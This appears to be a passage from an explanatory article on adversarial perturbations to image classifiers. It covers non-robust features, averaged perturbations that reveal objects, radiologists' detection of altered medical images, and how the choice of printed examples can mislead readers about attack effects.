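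Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues subtracted the altered image from the original, cut off the highest and lowest tenth of the values in each colour, and stretched the rest to the full range. This makes the pattern easy to see, but a fifth of the values in each colour end up at an extreme. A colour that hardly changed looks as strong as one that changed a lot. Because they subtracted the altered image, pixels that the attack brightened appear dark.

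Magnification can even create a recognisable picture, as Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, point out. Attacks usually cut off, or clip, any pixel value above white or below black. Suppose an attack shifts every pixel by +0.02 or −0.02 at random:

- A white pixel can't get brighter, so its change is either 0 or −0.02, and the average over many attacks is −0.01.
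- A black pixel can't get darker, so its average is +0.01.
- A mid-grey pixel can move either way, so its average is 0.

The averaged noise is therefore a faint negative of the photograph. Reversing and magnifying it reveals the original object, even though the attack was random. For this reason, Menn and colleagues didn't clip their images.

### A training set that looks mislabelled

Visible or not, a perturbation can contain information about a class that people don't see in the image. The best evidence comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. Their experiment has five steps:

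1. Train an ordinary network on real photographs.
2. Pick a wrong class for each training photograph.
3. Perturb the photograph slightly so that the network gives it the wrong class.
4. Replace the correct label with the wrong one. A photograph of a dog, for instance, is now labelled "frog".
5. Train a new network on these images and labels only, then test it on real, unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

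The perturbations had an ℓ2 size of at most 0.5 on CIFAR-10, which is about 2 grey levels per pixel value if spread evenly. Ilyas and colleagues ran no human study, but a dog perturbed by that amount almost certainly still looks like a dog to people. Someone looking through the training set would just think the labels were wrong.

The wrong labels were chosen in two ways. In the random version, each image got a random label, so a few kept their correct one by chance. In the swapped version, each class got the label of the next one in the list, so all dogs were labelled frogs and all frogs were labelled horses.

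| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, swapped labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

(Restricted ImageNet has nine groups of animals, the same nine as in Gaziv and colleagues' experiment.)

In the swapped version, a person who learned from what the pictures visibly show would, for example, call every dog a frog, and would score 0% on the test. The network scored 43.7%, compared with 10% for guessing, and followed the visible pattern in only 16.2% of cases. It must have learned mostly from the perturbations, and what it learned also applied to unperturbed photographs.

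Ilyas and colleagues explain this with *non-robust features*, patterns that help predict the class but that a small perturbation can reverse. For two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive. It is robust if the average stays positive even when an attacker chooses, for each image, the permitted perturbation δ that makes y · f(x + δ) as low as possible. If the average is 0.2 and an attacker can lower it by 0.5, the feature helps on ordinary photographs but, on average, points to the wrong class under attack.

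A control supports this explanation. When the researchers made the perturbations with an adversarially trained model, which relies less on such features, the network trained on the swapped set classified only 5.8% of real photographs correctly, and its answers matched the visible swap in 65.5% of cases.

Some of the accuracy might come from traces of the new class's visible features in the perturbations. Goh, whom Ilyas and colleagues cite, found that such traces could account for a small part of the accuracy in the random version. They are unlikely to explain the swapped version, where the visible features point to the wrong answer. More importantly, not every perturbation carries this information. Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a network can't learn to classify real photographs. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) also disputes how useful non-robust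 features are, arguing that truly useful ones should support other kinds of learning too.

An altered image that a paper describes as "unchanged" can look the same to people even though the file's contents differ. The human label is still "dog", so a classifier that answers "frog" is wrong by the definition used here. But the classifier isn't responding to meaningless noise, because the perturbation contains patterns that occur more often in photographs of frogs.

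### Averaging until the object appears

Menn and colleagues asked whether people could recognise anything in perturbations once the noise was gone. They used 270 networks to attack each of 200 ImageNet photographs from 20 classes. Each network attacked ten copies of a photograph, each with slightly different random noise. For each photograph, they averaged the resulting 2,700 perturbations.

Averaging many perturbations can expose a faint pattern they share. Suppose the pattern has a strength of 0.1 grey levels and is hidden by noise of 2 levels. If the noise is independent each time, averaging 2,700 perturbations reduces it by a factor of √2,700 ≈ 52, to about 0.04 levels, and the pattern stands out.

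For the human test, the researchers reversed the averaged perturbations and adjusted their brightness and contrast to match ordinary photographs. Twelve people judged each set of 50, choosing among the 20 classes. Excluding the highest and lowest score in each set, their average accuracy was 80.7%, compared with 5% for guessing.

People recognised the class of the original photograph. These attacks only had to make the network misclassify the image, not assign it a particular class, and they did so partly by lowering the object's contrast. For example, the perturbation darkens the bright parts of a shark and brightens the dark parts. Menn and colleagues call this the *masking effect*.

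The averaged perturbations also worked better as attacks. At ε = 0.02, ordinary perturbations made with one network reduced the average accuracy of three other networks to 63.3%, while the averaged ones reduced it to 13.2%. The part of the perturbation inside the object's outline was a much stronger attack than the part outside it, although it covered less of the image.

People saw only the averaged perturbations. The researchers tested single perturbations on a network, which scored about 5%, the same as guessing. The network scored 56% on the averaged perturbations, so it is a poor substitute for people, but its score on single perturbations gives no reason to think that anyone could recognise a shark in one.

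### Do the two findings contradict each other?

Ilyas and colleagues describe non-robust features as incomprehensible to people, while Menn and colleagues' participants recognised objects in perturbations. However, the relabelled training images in the first study carry information about the *new* class, while the human test in the second concerns the *original* one. For example, a faded shark that people can recognise doesn't help a network learn what a frog looks like.

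In Menn and colleagues' study, one kind of attack pushes an image towards a particular class. After averaging, a Siamese cat pushed towards "tiger" gained orange fur and stronger stripes, and a hen pushed towards "cock" gained a larger, redder crest. Menn and colleagues suggest that similar features partly explain why a network can learn from the relabelled images. Each image might contain a trace of the new class too faint and noisy for a person to see, which the network could learn by training on thousands of images.

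Some "non-robust" features are plausibly ordinary features at very low strength, but the evidence is thin. The researchers chose closely related animals because with a car and a snake, different networks change different things, and the changes cancel out when averaged. They also didn't test whether people could name the new class. People's choices between altered images of omelettes were slightly biased, which fits the idea but falls far short of recognition. A better test would average perturbations towards each CIFAR-10 class over many networks and ask people to name the target. If they could, the idea would be right for at least some non-robust features.

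### What specialists see

Almost anyone can tell whether a perturbed image still shows a dog or a particular digit, but few people can tell whether a perturbed X-ray still shows a partly collapsed lung. A majority vote among laypeople is therefore very weak evidence of what the X-ray shows, and specialists also miss alterations.

Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, used image generators to add cancerous tissue to normal mammograms and remove it from others. The alterations reversed a diagnostic program's answer in 69.1% of the cases it had got right. Five breast radiologists then judged 436 mammograms, half of them altered, as real, not real or unsure. They next trained on 100 sets, each with a real image, its altered version and the difference between the two, before judging 440 new images.

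Detection rates need a baseline, as in any single-image test, so this table also includes the real images that each radiologist did not judge to be real, including the few marked "unsure".

| Experience | Altered images spotted, before → after | Real images not accepted, before → after | Difference, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29% → 30% | 6% → 15% | 23 → 15 points |
| 13 years | 51% → 65% | 35% → 51% | 16 → 14 points |
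| 12 years | 35% → 51% | 0% → 3% | 35 → 48 points |
| 7 years | 71% → 70% | 6% → 5% | 65 → 65 points |
| Under 1 year | 44% → 27% | 39% → 35% | 5 → −8 points |

Zhou and colleagues consider the training promising because two radiologists spotted significantly more altered images afterwards. But the one with 13 years of experience also rejected many more real images, so that radiologist seems to have become more suspicious without getting better at telling real images from altered ones. Only the radiologist with 12 years of experience clearly improved. After the training, the least experienced radiologist rejected real images more often than altered ones.

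Unlike faint noise, these alterations were meant to change what the mammogram shows. If the generator inserts a convincing tumour and the program reports cancer, the program has classified the image correctly, although the result is wrong for the patient. The radiologists judged only whether the images were real, so the study doesn't show what they would have diagnosed.

In *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) used a diffusion model to rebuild each X-ray so that a classifier would misread it, and a clinician assessed whether the diagnostic interpretation had changed. It stayed the same for 95.9% of the images when the classifier checked only whether part of the lung had collapsed, but for 73.8% when it checked for many diseases. In the other 26.2%, the classifier's new answer may not be an error.

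The altered X-rays had an average structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.908. The exercise pictures in *Fighting Fire with Fire* mostly kept their content at a much lower SSIM, but a diagnosis can depend on a faint shadow that hardly affects the score. Pal and colleagues say that such scores can't show that an image keeps its diagnostic content. But their figures seem to come from a single clinician, and without repeat readings of unaltered X-rays, we can't tell how often that clinician would have changed a diagnosis anyway.

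Other studies from 2026 use more readers but don't all test the same thing. In *When Background Matters*, three medical interns supervised by a senior expert rated how closely altered scans resembled the originals, a measure of visible quality rather than diagnosis. In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, four radiologists judged whether X-rays were real or generated. They were also given the patient's age, sex and main finding, which is closer to hospital practice than judging an image alone.

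*Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026) sets a stricter rule for checking whether an edit changed what an image shows. The researchers erase a lesion and ask specialists, who don't know how each image was edited, whether the lesion is still there. They accept an editing tool only if they can be 95% confident that at most 10% of its erasures failed. With 36 images per tool, even one failure is too many. But when two radiologists read an image, the erasure counts as a failure only if both still see the lesion. An image passes if only one of them sees it, although many doctors might agree with that radiologist.

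### Who picked the pictures?

Most readers of a paper see only the few altered images printed in it. Suppose an attack changes 30% of images so much that they no longer show their original class. Six examples picked at random would all still show it only about 12% of the time (0.7⁶), but authors who choose from a hundred results can easily find six that do. They may do this without meaning to mislead anyone, because it is natural to illustrate a method with images on which it worked.

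*Biomedical Research Images Manipulated by Generative AI to Alter Scientific Outcomes* reports this kind of selection. The researchers had an AI model falsify figures from published studies, typically over five to ten attempts, and discarded the failures before testing whether scientists could spot the fakes. That makes sense for studying fraud, since a fraudster would do the same, but it means the detection rate applies only to the fakes they kept.

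A fixed rule keeps researchers from choosing which images to show. Carlini and Wagner show the first image of each digit in the dataset, and Menn and colleagues fill out their extra examples with the first file in each class. Even so, ten images without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of about 26%, by the same calculation used for Dia and colleagues' fifty images.

Shrinking an image for print can also hide noise. At a quarter of the original width, each printed pixel averages 16 original ones, which reduces independent noise to a quarter of its strength. *RobMedNAS* shows selected MRI slices with noise of ε = 0.15 and calls it too subtle for human eyes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is 38 grey levels, more than nine times the noise people noticed on the panda. The paper may use a different scale, but a small figure isn't enough to tell whether people would see the noise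 at full size.

*Enhancing Adversarial Defense via Brain Activity Integration Without Adversarial Examples* goes further and treats one selected photograph and its altered versions as confirmation that the images are "indistinguishable". The paper adds a numerical check, requiring a signal-to-noise score (PSNR) above 40 decibels. But its perturbations are at most 2 grey levels, and any such perturbation scores at least

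20 × log₁₀(255 / 2) ≈ 42 decibels,

whatever the picture shows. The attacks could not have failed this check. The conclusion is probably right at 2 levels for most photographs, but it follows from the limit on the perturbation and not from the check.

A printed example is much better evidence that an attack can change an image's class than that it usually preserves it. If readers see a 3 where the original showed an 8, that pair proves that the attack can change the class, at least for those readers. If they still see an 8, they don't learn how often the attack preserves the class in other images, or whether the file now contains patterns typical of a 3. Researchers need a random sample to estimate how often the class is preserved, and viewers who can recognise the content but don't know the intended answer. They also have to measure what else is in the file, for example by training another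 network on the altered images, as Ilyas and colleagues did.
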